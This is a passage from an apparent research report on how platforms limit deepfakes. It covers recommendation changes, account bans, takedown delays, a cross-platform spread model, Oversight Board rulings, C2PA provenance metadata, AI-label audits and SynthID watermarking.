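A simple comparison of before and after can mislead if sharing was already rising or falling. The researchers therefore fitted an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend forward and tests whether the later data jump away from it or change direction. Sharing of the conspiracy videos and the extreme channels turned significantly downward on both platforms, while sharing of mainstream news turned upward. Sharing of videos from the conspiracy channels, however, showed no significant change on Twitter and jumped on Reddit. Perhaps those channels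 had moved to milder videos that YouTube still recommended, or their fans were sharing more to make up for the lost recommendations.

On 1 February 2019, a week after the announcement, YouTube removed a feature that let creators tweet their new videos automatically, and links to YouTube on Twitter dropped sharply. Measuring each group as a share of all YouTube links corrects for this only if the groups had used the feature equally. Reddit had no similar drop in YouTube links, and the conspiracy videos fell further there, so the feature's removal is unlikely to explain the whole result.

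This means a platform can reduce the sharing of synthetic media elsewhere if many people would otherwise have discovered the item through its recommendations. TikTok may be able to do this with a fake that starts there, since it recommends videos even from accounts that nobody follows. But Buntain and colleagues counted links, and demoting a video on TikTok doesn't affect a copy that somebody has already saved and uploaded to X.

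### Banning people and forums

A platform can also act against the person who posts, and here the evidence for acting alone is stronger. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) covers 165 bans of 101 influencers by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between 2016 and 2021. Earlier researchers had mostly counted posts on one or two sites, so they could miss an audience that had moved elsewhere. This study measured Google searches for each influencer's name and visits to their Wikipedia page, since people can do both wherever they first heard the name.

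The study used difference-in-differences, comparing each banned influencer with others whom platforms banned only later. Suppose attention to a banned influencer falls from 100 to 40 while attention to those not yet banned falls from 100 to 90. The method assumes that the first influencer would also have ended at 90 without the ban. Since 40 is 56% below 90, the estimated effect of the ban is −56%.

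Attention to the influencers jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. After 12 months, a ban had reduced it by an estimated 63% on Google (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). The fall was larger for influencers who had been popular and for those banned for misinformation, although only 23 of the bans were for misinformation. Temporary bans did not differ significantly from permanent ones, but the margin of error was too wide to show that they work equally well.

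Some of the decline could be due to the scandal behind the ban. The researchers argue that a scandal can only raise attention, so the ban's true effect must be at least as large as their estimate. That is plausible, but a scandal could also put people off, in which case part of the decline would have happened without a ban. Searches are also an imperfect measure, because a devoted fan who watches an influencer on the video site Rumble every day doesn't need to look up the name.

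Bans may affect devoted fans least. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, Parler's users moved to similar sites such as Gab, and their total activity on such sites did not fall. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that banning an influencer mainly cuts off people who came across the influencer's material by chance, while those who seek it out will follow it elsewhere.

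Three years earlier, many of the same researchers had studied what happens to the people who do follow. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two Reddit forums whose members moved to their own websites. Reddit took away most members' ability to post in The_Donald in February 2020, and it banned r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. The researchers compared 120 days of posts on Reddit with 120 days on the new sites, a total of over six million posts.

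Both communities shrank. Compared with its earlier daily average, The_Donald lost about 55% of its posts, 65% of its active users and 30% of its newcomers. The r/Incels community lost about 73% of its posts, and its other losses were larger still, because it had been growing quickly until the ban. Posts per head rose among the remaining members because the casual members stayed behind. The researchers matched people who used the same username on both sites, 8,651 from The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they posted less after the move.

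After the move, the share of highly toxic posts among those mentioning The_Donald's favourite targets, such as Democrats and communists, immediately rose by 42%. The researchers measured toxicity with Google's Perspective software, which rates how abusive a text is. The matched users also became about 32% more toxic, so the change was not only due to the angriest members being the ones who moved. These users wrote "we" about 20% more often, which the researchers read as a sign of stronger group identity. On the r/Incels site, most of these measures did not change significantly.

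As a rough estimate, if The_Donald had 45% as many posts as before, and those about its targets were 1.42 times as likely to be toxic, it would have produced about 64% as many toxic posts. The true number may be lower, because members also mentioned those targets less often at first. But the smaller group may still have been more dangerous, and the researchers say they can't tell whether less activity by more extreme people is an improvement. Some members also probably moved to sites the study did not cover, which would make the losses look larger than they were.

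These results probably overstate how much one platform can do to stop a single deepfake. A banned influencer or forum has to rebuild an audience, usually on a smaller site, but anyone who has saved a video can post it on another large platform that already has millions of users. The fake Carney announcement appeared in eighteen posts on X, and TikTok's removal of the original did not reduce their audience. Bans may work better against operations that rely on accounts they have built up, but a network like Stolen Faces, with accounts on both TikTok and Instagram, loses only part of its audience when one company acts.

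### How fast a platform removes a post

How many people a platform can protect also depends on how quickly it acts. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, measured takedown delays using a public database where the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to record their moderation decisions. They counted the days from posting to removal for the 2024 entries that platforms had marked as removals of illegal content.

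They summarised each platform's delays with a single number, τ, the average time that illegal content stays up. In their model the chance that an item is still online after *t* days is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

On an exponential decay curve, the estimated average time an illegal item stayed up on TikTok was 6 days, so about 85% would still be up after one day and 31% after a week. The average was 31 days for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. The researchers call these estimates optimistic because some items stayed up far longer than the curve predicts.

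The ranking of platforms is less reliable than it looks. About 92% of YouTube's entries concerned copyright, which has little to do with how YouTube handles a harmful deepfake. YouTube's average delay for hate speech was 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. The sample also excludes removals that platforms classify as breaches of their own rules, which make up more than 99% of all removals. The most relevant figure for synthetic media is probably TikTok's 6-day delay for non-consensual intimate imagery, based on about 12,000 cases, though the category doesn't separate real images from AI-made ones.

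Platforms say they usually respond within a day of receiving a complaint. If so, most of the delay comes before anyone reports the item or software detects it. Each re-upload restarts this wait, because the receiving platform has to find the new copy itself.

To estimate the effect of the delays, Truong and colleagues simulated a social network of 10,006 accounts and 1.8 million follower links taken from real Twitter data. At each step, an account could write a new message, reshare one from its feed or do nothing. About 1% of new messages were illegal, and each of these had a fixed chance per step of being deleted from every feed. The researchers set that chance to produce a chosen average delay, then compared the results with runs in which nothing was removed.

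Removing illegal content after an average delay of under nine hours cut the amount in people's feeds, and the number of times people saw it, by at least 95%. With a delay of one day, the number of people who saw any illegal content fell by only about 60%. Removal after around 46 days barely reduced the amount in circulation, and the average removal on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube came too late to reduce that amount meaningfully.

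The simulation contains one network, and a message that the software deletes never returns. On a real platform, someone may have saved the message and can post it again. Fast removal is therefore likely to help less against a deepfake that people want to keep online than it does in the simulation. The model also leaves out recommended posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, which is how many people find videos on TikTok.

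### Two platforms that feed each other

A model must include at least two platforms to show what happens when removed material comes back. Murdock, Carley and Yağan simulated Reddit and Twitter together in 2024. A much simpler model with four invented numbers is enough to show why action on one platform can fail, and why some actions fail more than others.

Imagine a fake video on platforms A and B, and count the new copies in rounds of, say, one day. On average:

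- each copy on A leads to 0.5 new copies on A and 0.3 on B in the next round;
- each copy on B leads to 0.2 new copies on A and 0.95 on B.

Each copy produces new ones for one round only. If *a* and *b* are the new copies on the two platforms in round *n*, the next round brings

$$a_{n+1} = 0.5\,a_n + 0.2\,b_n, \qquad b_{n+1} = 0.3\,a_n + 0.95\,b_n$$

If nobody carried the video from one platform to the other, it would die out on both. A hundred copies on A would lead to 50, then 25. On B the decline would be slower, from 100 to 95 and then to 90.

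The video would die out on either platform alone, but it grows because copies on each lead to copies on the other. A hundred copies on B lead to 95 more on B and 20 on A. Those 20 lead to 10 more on A, then 5, and so on, for a total of 40. Each of the 40 leads to 0.3 copies back on B, or 12 in all. So 100 copies on B eventually lead to 95 + 12 = 107 more on B.

The growth per round is a little lower than 7%, because the copies that go by way of A take longer to come back. To find it, suppose that both platforms grow by the same factor *g* each round, so that *ga* = 0.5*a* + 0.2*b* and *gb* = 0.3*a* + 0.95*b*. Combining the two equations gives

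$$(g - 0.5)(g - 0.95) = 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

The larger solution, *g* ≈ 1.06, is the system's largest eigenvalue, so after the first few rounds the number of new copies grows by about 6% per round. The smaller solution, 0.39, describes a part of the pattern that soon fades.

Now suppose that A stops all resharing inside its own service, so that 0.5 becomes 0. People still carry copies from B to A and back. A hundred copies on B lead to 95 new ones through resharing on B and 20 on A, and those 20 lead to 6 more on B, for a total of 101 there. Because of this exchange between the platforms, the video keeps growing, though only by about 1% per round.

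If A instead leaves its own resharing alone and blocks re-uploads from B, 0.2 becomes 0. Copies on A die out by themselves, and copies on B no longer lead to more copies on B by way of A, so every 100 copies on B lead to only 95 new ones there. The factor *g* falls to 0.95, and the number of new copies shrinks by about 5% per round. This table shows the total number of new copies on both platforms in each round, starting with 100 copies on A.

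| Round | A does nothing | A stops its own resharing | A blocks re-uploads from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| 5 | 81 | 35 | 53 |
| 10 | 107 | 37 | 40 |
| 20 | 188 | 41 | 24 |
| 50 | 1,008 | 54 | 5 |

The time period matters as well as the growth rate. Stopping resharing on A leads to fewer copies for the first 11 rounds, and blocking re-uploads leads to fewer after that. If a round is a day, most news stories are over within those 11 rounds. A platform worried about the last week of an election campaign might reasonably stop resharing, while one dealing with intimate images that could circulate for years would do better to block re-uploads. A platform could also do both.

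A doesn't have to catch every re-upload from B, but it would have to catch more than about 58% for the number of copies to shrink. If it caught half, 100 copies on B would still give rise to 101, so the number would grow slowly. A would need some way of recognising the files, such as matching them at upload against a list of known fakes.

The model is much simpler than real platforms. Its rates stay constant, whereas people get bored with a video and a large platform eventually runs out of people who haven't seen it. It also assumes that blocking a video on A doesn't lead anyone to post it on B instead, an effect that Sanderson and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out. It counts copies, not views, though one copy may get three views and another three million. The outcome also depends on the numbers chosen. If each copy on B led to an average of 1.05 more on B, the video would keep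 spreading there whatever A did, and only B could stop it.

### An order that binds one company

Meta refers some of its hardest moderation cases to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, and agrees to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. On 17 September 2026, the board ordered Meta to take down two deepfakes on Facebook.

In November 2025, a user posted a short video of a Labour councillor in Scotland apparently saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor and one other person reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. When the board took up the case, Meta defended leaving the video online. The company's own account, also titled *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), says that the clip was about the actions of some refugees,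 seemed intended as comedy and didn't need an AI label.

A majority of the board disagreed and ruled that the video broke Meta's rules on hateful conduct, because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. The majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label if only the misinformation rules had applied. One minority thought the video was political speech about the councillor's supposed views, not hate speech. Another thought misinformation was enough reason to remove it, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

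The board removed the video for what it said about refugees, under a rule that Meta wrote. A copy on X or TikTok would come under a different rule and different reviewers, who could reach the opposite decision without anyone making a mistake.

The other deepfake was an altered news interview with a young woman who campaigns on women's health. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes how she appeared to claim an official health post and give advice on healthy eating while eating junk food. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, identifies her as a Muslim campaigner. Meta had found no breach of its bullying rules. It promised to comply with the board's order within seven days, and to act on identical content in the same context where this was technically and operationally possible. This promise covers an exact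 copy on Facebook, but perhaps not one with a new caption, and it has no effect on a copy on another company's platform.

The order was also late. The councillor's video had been up for about ten months, and it and the rest of its album had received more than 5,000 views. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, removing something after that long has practically no effect on how many people see it. Removal may still matter to the councillor, whose name and face stay attached to the words for as long as the video is online.

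The Oversight Board can affect more than one post through its recommendations, and it made nine of them in September. It wants Meta to use high-risk labels more widely, do more to limit the spread of deceptive AI content, punish accounts that repeatedly share it and publish data on when it applies labels. Meta has to reply to the recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* explains. In an earlier 2026 decision, about an AI video of the conflict between Israel and Iran, the board noted that deceptive AI content spreads across different companies' platforms and told Meta to use tools from across the industry as well as its own. Sanderson and colleagues warned in 2021 that the board might have little effect if its authority stopped at one company's platforms, and it still has no power over X, TikTok or YouTube.

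## Do AI labels and provenance metadata survive re-uploading?

X could label a copy of a video that Meta had removed from Facebook if the file still contained a record showing that AI had made it. OpenAI, Google and other AI companies now add such records to their files using C2PA, the main standard for signed provenance metadata. In most tests so far, the record did not survive the first upload.

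AI labels and provenance metadata can fail to carry over in two ways. A platform may not recognise the signal in an uploaded file, so its viewers see no label. It may also destroy the signal while processing the file, so the next platform has nothing to recognise. Either failure can happen without the other. In an October 2025 test, YouTube disclosed that a clip was synthetic but removed the metadata, so the next platform could not have learned this from the file.

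### What a C2PA manifest contains

C2PA is both a provenance standard and the industry coalition that writes it. The coalition calls a file's provenance record a manifest, which has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, such as how it was made. The claim lists the assertions, and the claim signature is a digital signature on the claim, made with the signer's secret key.

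Every manifest must include two particular assertions. One lists the actions that produced the file. For a video that an AI model makes from a text prompt, C2PA's developer guidance gives the action as "c2pa.created" and the source type as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the standard term for a trained model's output. The other assertion, called the hard binding, holds a cryptographic hash of the file.

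A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes. C2PA recommends SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code. Changing even one byte of the file changes a cryptographic hash completely, whereas the perceptual hashes that researchers used to trace memes change by only a few bits when somebody resizes a picture.

The manifest normally sits inside the file it describes, so the hash has to skip the bytes that the manifest occupies. If *F* stands for all the other bytes, the tool that makes the file stores

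$$h = \text{SHA-256}(F)$$

in the hard binding. The claim contains a hash of each assertion, including the one that holds *h*, so the signature protects them all.

Suppose somebody later opens a file whose bytes outside the manifest are *F′*. Checking software then does three things:

1. It checks the signature on the claim and traces the signer's certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.
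2. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
3. It recomputes the hash of the file and tests whether SHA-256(*F′*) = *h*.

If all three checks pass, a known company signed these statements about exactly this file. The statements could still be false, because a valid signature certifies only who signed the metadata and that nobody has changed it since (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026).

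*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) describes another gap. The third check covers only the bytes included in the hash, and C2PA lets tools exclude the manifest itself and ordinary metadata, such as a photo's location. Somebody could change that metadata without failing the check. C2PA advises toolmakers to include ordinary metadata in the hash where they can.

A missing manifest doesn't show whether a file is synthetic. Many cameras and editing programs don't add one, and anyone can remove one by taking a screenshot.

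### What transcoding does to the manifest

Transcoding turns an uploaded file into what C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls a rendition, whose bytes are different even if a viewer notices no change.

If the platform copies the old manifest into the rendition, the first two checks still pass because the assertions, claim and signature are unchanged. The third fails because *F′* differs from *F*, and the C2PA specification requires checking software to reject the manifest in this case. So a platform can preserve every byte of the metadata and still pass on an invalid record.

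The hash ties a manifest to one file. If it doesn't match, the manifest still shows that OpenAI, for instance, signed a statement that some video was AI-generated, but not that the statement was about this video. Anybody could copy that manifest into a genuine video of a police shooting, and software that ignored the mismatch would make the video look fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* calls this a reversal attack, one that makes authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic.

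The standard addresses this by having the platform sign a new manifest that cites the old one. The platform checks the incoming file before transcoding it, while all three checks still work. It then transcodes the file, computes a new hash and writes a new actions assertion. It lists the incoming file as an "ingredient", marks it as the parent of the new file, and records the result of its check. Finally, it puts both manifests in the new file and signs the new claim with its own key.

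If a user then downloads the clip from TikTok and posts it on X, X can check TikTok's hash against the file. It can also check OpenAI's signature on the older manifest, but not OpenAI's hash, because X doesn't have the original file. X has to trust TikTok's claim that this clip came from the one OpenAI signed. If X adds a third manifest that cites TikTok's, the next platform has to trust X as well. This is weaker evidence than the original manifest, but much better than a file with no manifest.

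C2PA also offers a way to recover a manifest after a platform has removed it. The creator stores a copy in an online repository, and software finds that copy using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture.

### A simpler field without a signature

Some AI tools use a simpler record called the digital source type, defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. It is a single property in a picture's ordinary metadata, with a value from a fixed list that C2PA manifests also use. Meta AI puts the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in a picture's ordinary metadata, while ChatGPT puts it inside a signed manifest.

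The simpler field has no signature or file hash, so a platform can transcode a picture and copy the field across without invalidating anything. But anyone with metadata-editing software can delete the field or add it to a real photograph. It works well for people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Since some platforms read only one format, IPTC recommends that AI companies use both.

### The reasons for dropping metadata

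Platforms removed metadata from pictures before AI images became a problem, usually to protect users' privacy or reduce file size. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, cites earlier work on Facebook removing metadata for privacy and Twitter losing it during image compression.

Privacy is a good reason to remove some metadata, since the location a phone saves with a photo can reveal someone's home address. But a platform can protect users without deleting all of it. When a platform signs a new manifest, C2PA lets it redact private assertions from the old one, which could include the user's prompt for an AI image, as long as the new manifest records that something was removed. The standard forbids redacting the actions assertion, which records that AI made the file. The IPTC field contains no personal details.

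File size is a weaker reason. A manifest with thumbnails can be large relative to a small JPEG, so C2PA lets companies compress it or store it elsewhere and leave only an address in the file. Compression doesn't work with the hashing method C2PA uses for MP4 videos, but those files are usually so large that a manifest adds little.

A better objection is that signing takes computing work. C2PA advises developers to create manifests as rarely as possible, because the software has to produce a signature each time and may have to fetch certificate information online. A video platform usually makes several renditions of each upload for different screens and connection speeds, and each would need its own signature because its bytes differ. But the platform could sign only the version it offers for download, since that is the one people are most likely to post elsewhere. TikTok already attaches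 Content Credentials to downloaded files, so none of these reasons seems decisive for a large platform.

### Why the label isn't in the file

AI labels disappear on re-upload because a download contains the video file but not the post's entry in the platform's database. If a creator ticks a box to disclose the use of AI, or the platform's own software flags the video, only the platform has a record of it. To make the label travel with the video, the platform would have to write it into the file, either as text across the picture or as metadata. TikTok (2025) acknowledged in November 2025 that labels may disappear when people re-upload or edit content elsewhere, and said it was testing an invisible watermark as an extra safeguard.

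### One video on eight platforms

In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, including the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted it on eight major platforms using the default settings, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

All eight platforms removed the video's Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content," didn't mention AI and appeared in the description, which viewers had to open.

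One video is a tiny sample, and a different clip might have received a different number of labels. The metadata removal is stronger evidence because it happened on every platform. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had mentioned only images. Even so, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all sat on C2PA's steering committee.

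A platform may read a file's metadata and still not show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the companies behind the C2PA standard, told the publication Indicator that many platforms read C2PA metadata but sometimes use it only internally. From the outside, this looks the same as not reading it, and viewers get no warning in either case.

### Two audits by Indicator

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, ran a much larger test in the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but none from other companies' tools.

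Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Each company controlled both the software that made the content and the platform that received it, so neither needed an industry standard to recognise it.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the platform, and the device used for the upload.

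Much of the variation came from platforms reading different kinds of metadata. According to IPTC's analysis, LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google, which sign C2PA manifests, but nothing from Meta AI, which uses the plain IPTC field. Pinterest recognised the IPTC field and OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, because OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard. Instagram seemed to read the IPTC field but not C2PA.

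This probably explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at 67%. Each recognised the output of two of the three companies, so if Indicator used about the same number of files from each company, both would label about two-thirds. But they missed different files. LinkedIn would have labelled a picture from Gemini but not one from Meta AI, and Pinterest would have done the opposite.

These failures are relatively easy to fix, because the information was in the file and another platform could read it. Indicator uploaded the original files directly, though, so its results don't show how platforms handle copies saved from other platforms.

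### Ten tools and four platforms

In the most detailed audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested files from ten AI tools in September 2026. Some tools couldn't make both an image and a video, so the test covered 17 files. The researchers checked each file with four free tools: a metadata viewer, C2PA's public checker, OpenAI's checker for its own images and Google's checker for SynthID watermarks. Fifteen files carried at least one machine-readable sign that they were AI-generated.

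The researchers then posted the files publicly from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They uploaded only videos to YouTube, so there were 59 uploads in all. After 24 hours, the platforms had put automatic AI labels on 36 of them, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

The following table sorts these results by what the files contained.

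| Machine-readable signal in the file | Tools | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest that the public checker could read | Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI, Runway | 38 | 28 (74%) |
| Other AI metadata | HappyHorse, Kling AI, Meta AI | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| None | Luma | 7 | 2 (29%) |

The platforms failed to label 23 uploads. In 18 of those cases, the file contained a signal that free tools could read, so the platform either didn't recognise the signal or didn't act on it. TikTok and YouTube, for example, labelled every Gemini file and no OpenAI files, although both sets of files had valid manifests. YouTube also failed to label a video with a valid manifest from Grok, the AI tool on X, but labelled a Luma video with no machine-readable signal. So a platform that says it supports C2PA won't necessarily label every C2PA file.

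The groups in the table are small and contain different tools, so the percentages could change a lot with a few more files. The study also used only one account over a short time, with at most one image and one video from each tool.

### What remained after the download

When the researchers ran the same four checks on the downloaded copies, most of the original signals were missing. The loss affected files the platforms had labelled as well as files they had missed. X, for instance, labelled both OpenAI files, but a person who saved OpenAI's image from X would usually get a copy without its signed manifest.

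TikTok's own labels usually remained in downloaded files, where both the metadata viewer and the C2PA checker could detect them. Some YouTube files also contained C2PA signals.

TikTok writes a label into a file only if it has applied one to the post. It failed to label seven of the 17 files, including both from OpenAI, so those files probably left TikTok without their original metadata or a new label. This fits the Washington Post's result eleven months earlier. TikTok hadn't recognised the Sora video, so it had no label to attach when it removed OpenAI's metadata.

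The two failures could combine. Instagram labelled OpenAI's test image when the researchers uploaded the original. If somebody had first posted it on TikTok, saved it and uploaded that copy to Instagram, the file would probably have had no manifest. Instagram might still have found the watermark, if it checks for one, or identified the image in some other way, but it doesn't disclose enough about its methods to confirm this.

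None of these audits followed a file from one platform to another. Indicator and the Washington Post uploaded original files, and Rijsbosch and colleagues stopped after the download. They measured how often a platform labels an original and what remains in the file after download, but not how often a second platform labels the copy. That rate is probably lower than 61%, since copies contain fewer signals. An audit could measure it by saving each file from one platform, posting it on the next and repeating this for every pair of platforms.

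### How much has improved?

The four audits used different platforms and tools, so their totals don't form a neat trend.

| Audit | Files or posts | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | 8 | 1 platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 33% labelled |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files | 5 | 14% to 67%, depending on the platform |
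| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files | 4 | 61% labelled |

A fairer comparison uses only files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator tested in March. Instagram labelled all five of these files in September, up from 14% of Indicator's images in March. TikTok labelled three of five, up from about a third, and YouTube labelled one of two, about the same as before. Five files are too few to give a precise rate, but Instagram's change is too large to be luck. Instagram also labelled files with C2PA manifests in September, which it had seemed unable to do in March.

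OpenAI had also improved its labeling. In October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor Content Credentials to its videos. Rijsbosch and colleagues later made a video with a Sora model through OpenAI's developer site, and it came with a valid Content Credentials manifest.

Platforms also rely less on creators to add the labels. In *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with AI-related hashtags and found very few that TikTok seemed to have labelled itself. Among the 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, creators had applied only 37% of the AI labels on TikTok. The difference is large, although the samples aren't directly comparable because Kuipers searched only for AI hashtags and the later team also searched for news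 topics.

Most of this improvement is in recognising incoming signals. TikTok is the only platform with clear evidence of consistent progress in passing them on.

### Deepfakes already in circulation

Files fresh from an AI tool are the easiest case because nobody has had a chance to remove the signals. To study ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for labels on the 400 posts they had found through words linked to public risks, such as "war", and on 100 more found through words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Two or three of them examined each post and settled disagreements by discussion.

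Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes (33%) from the risk-related searches had an AI label from the platform's labelling system. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 20% to 47%. The count seems to include labels that creators added themselves, so the platforms' own detection may have caught fewer than 14.

Among the 59 deepfakes with available view counts, the median had 160,000 views and the average was 8 million, because a few had very large audiences. Some of the 59 came from the AI-related searches, so these figures don't show how many people saw the unlabelled ones.

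Labels were much more common on posts found by searching for AI-related words. People who put "madewithai" in a caption are probably more willing to disclose AI use and less likely to remove the metadata. The posts from the risk-related searches are therefore a better test of what happens when the uploader doesn't help.

The gap between 33% in this sample and 61% in the upload test fits the idea that many posts had lost their signals before they reached the platform, but doesn't prove it. Some of the deepfakes may have come from tools that add no signals, and the upload test used one simple prompt, while the sample's subjects ranged from fake war footage to politicians. Nobody outside the platforms can see what metadata a file had when it arrived, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes had a signal that the platform missed.

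The researchers classified a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI had an AI label. In these cases, the platform or the creator may have had information that experts couldn't get from watching the video, which is a strong reason to keep provenance signals intact.

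Some labels are also easy to miss. TikTok and X show all their labels directly on or beside the post. In the larger sample, 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

### YouTube's automatic detection

In May 2026, YouTube began rolling out an AI labeling system that doesn't depend on metadata. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that the company adds a label when its software detects significant photorealistic AI content in a video whose creator hasn't said whether it uses AI. YouTube also moved its labels for realistic AI content from the description to just below the player, or onto the picture for Shorts. It hasn't specified how the detection works, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

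Detection of this kind could help most with re-uploads, since it may recognise a video after every other signal has gone. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of YouTube posts with labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July 2026 onwards, and they suggest that the new system may be responsible. The system may also explain the label on the Luma video. But the share could also have risen because there were more AI videos or because more creators disclosed their use of AI. YouTube hasn't published error rates.

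Detection software makes mistakes, and a wrong label could lead viewers to dismiss a genuine video. YouTube therefore lets creators change most labels its detection system applies. They can't change a label if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or contains C2PA metadata showing that AI made all of it.

Treating strong and weak evidence differently is sensible, but it gives deceptive uploaders a reason to remove the metadata. The label is permanent if they leave the metadata in, but without it YouTube may not detect the AI content, and if it does, they can change the disclosure to "No". YouTube can partly counter this by having staff review a video and add a label that the creator can't remove, and by penalising people who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content.

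The new system also does little to help other platforms. YouTube can now label a clip that arrived without metadata, but the researchers found C2PA signals in only some of the files they downloaded from YouTube. If someone screen-records that clip and posts it on X, YouTube's label is lost unless it is visible in the recording, and X has to work out whether the clip is real.

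## Do invisible watermarks and AI detectors work where metadata is lost?

When someone screen-records a YouTube clip and posts the recording on X, the generator's metadata is lost, but the picture and sound remain. These may contain an invisible watermark that the AI company added, which X can read if it has the matching detector. They may also contain unintended statistical traces from the AI model, which software called a classifier can look for. Watermarks are more reliable, but they only work for files from companies that add them.

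### How SynthID adds and reads its mark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of a watermark in wide use. It describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID marks still images. After the AI model finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder makes small changes to pixels across the whole image, which still looks the same to a viewer. A separate network, called the decoder or detector, can then score any image, and the software reports a watermark if the score is above a set threshold. The detector doesn't need the original picture or the prompt.

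Google trains the two networks together. Between them, software alters each image at random, for example by compressing, cropping or rotating it, so that the decoder learns to find the mark in damaged copies. The training goal is

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original image, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *τ* the random alteration. The function *ℓ* penalises wrong answers, and 𝔼 averages this penalty over many images and alterations. The first term penalises the networks for missing a mark, and the second for reporting one in an unmarked image. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and marked images below a limit *ε*.

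A higher limit would allow a stronger mark, but people might notice it. Google's developers therefore compared marked and unmarked images side by side, aiming for a mark so faint that they could do little better than guess which was which. Logos, black-and-white pictures and nearly uniform images have the least room to hide a signal. Gowal and colleagues note that a company using SynthID can choose to leave such images unmarked, so it may release some pictures without the watermark.

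Because the encoder adds the watermark to finished pictures, Google can use it with any image model and check all the pictures with one detector. Google can keep improving the detector, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures that are already circulating.

### Missed marks and false alarms

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more watermarks. Suppose the scores of unmarked images follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of marked images have the same spread but average 6 after light processing and 4 after heavy processing. These invented numbers give the following error rates.

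| Threshold | Unmarked images wrongly flagged | Marks missed after light processing | Marks missed after heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 1% | 39% |

A platform that only adds a label might accept the middle threshold, while one that deletes posts automatically would want the highest.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many wrong labels, because most uploads have no mark. If 10,000 of a million uploads are marked, a detector that finds them all and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 990 false labels. About 9% of its labels would be wrong.

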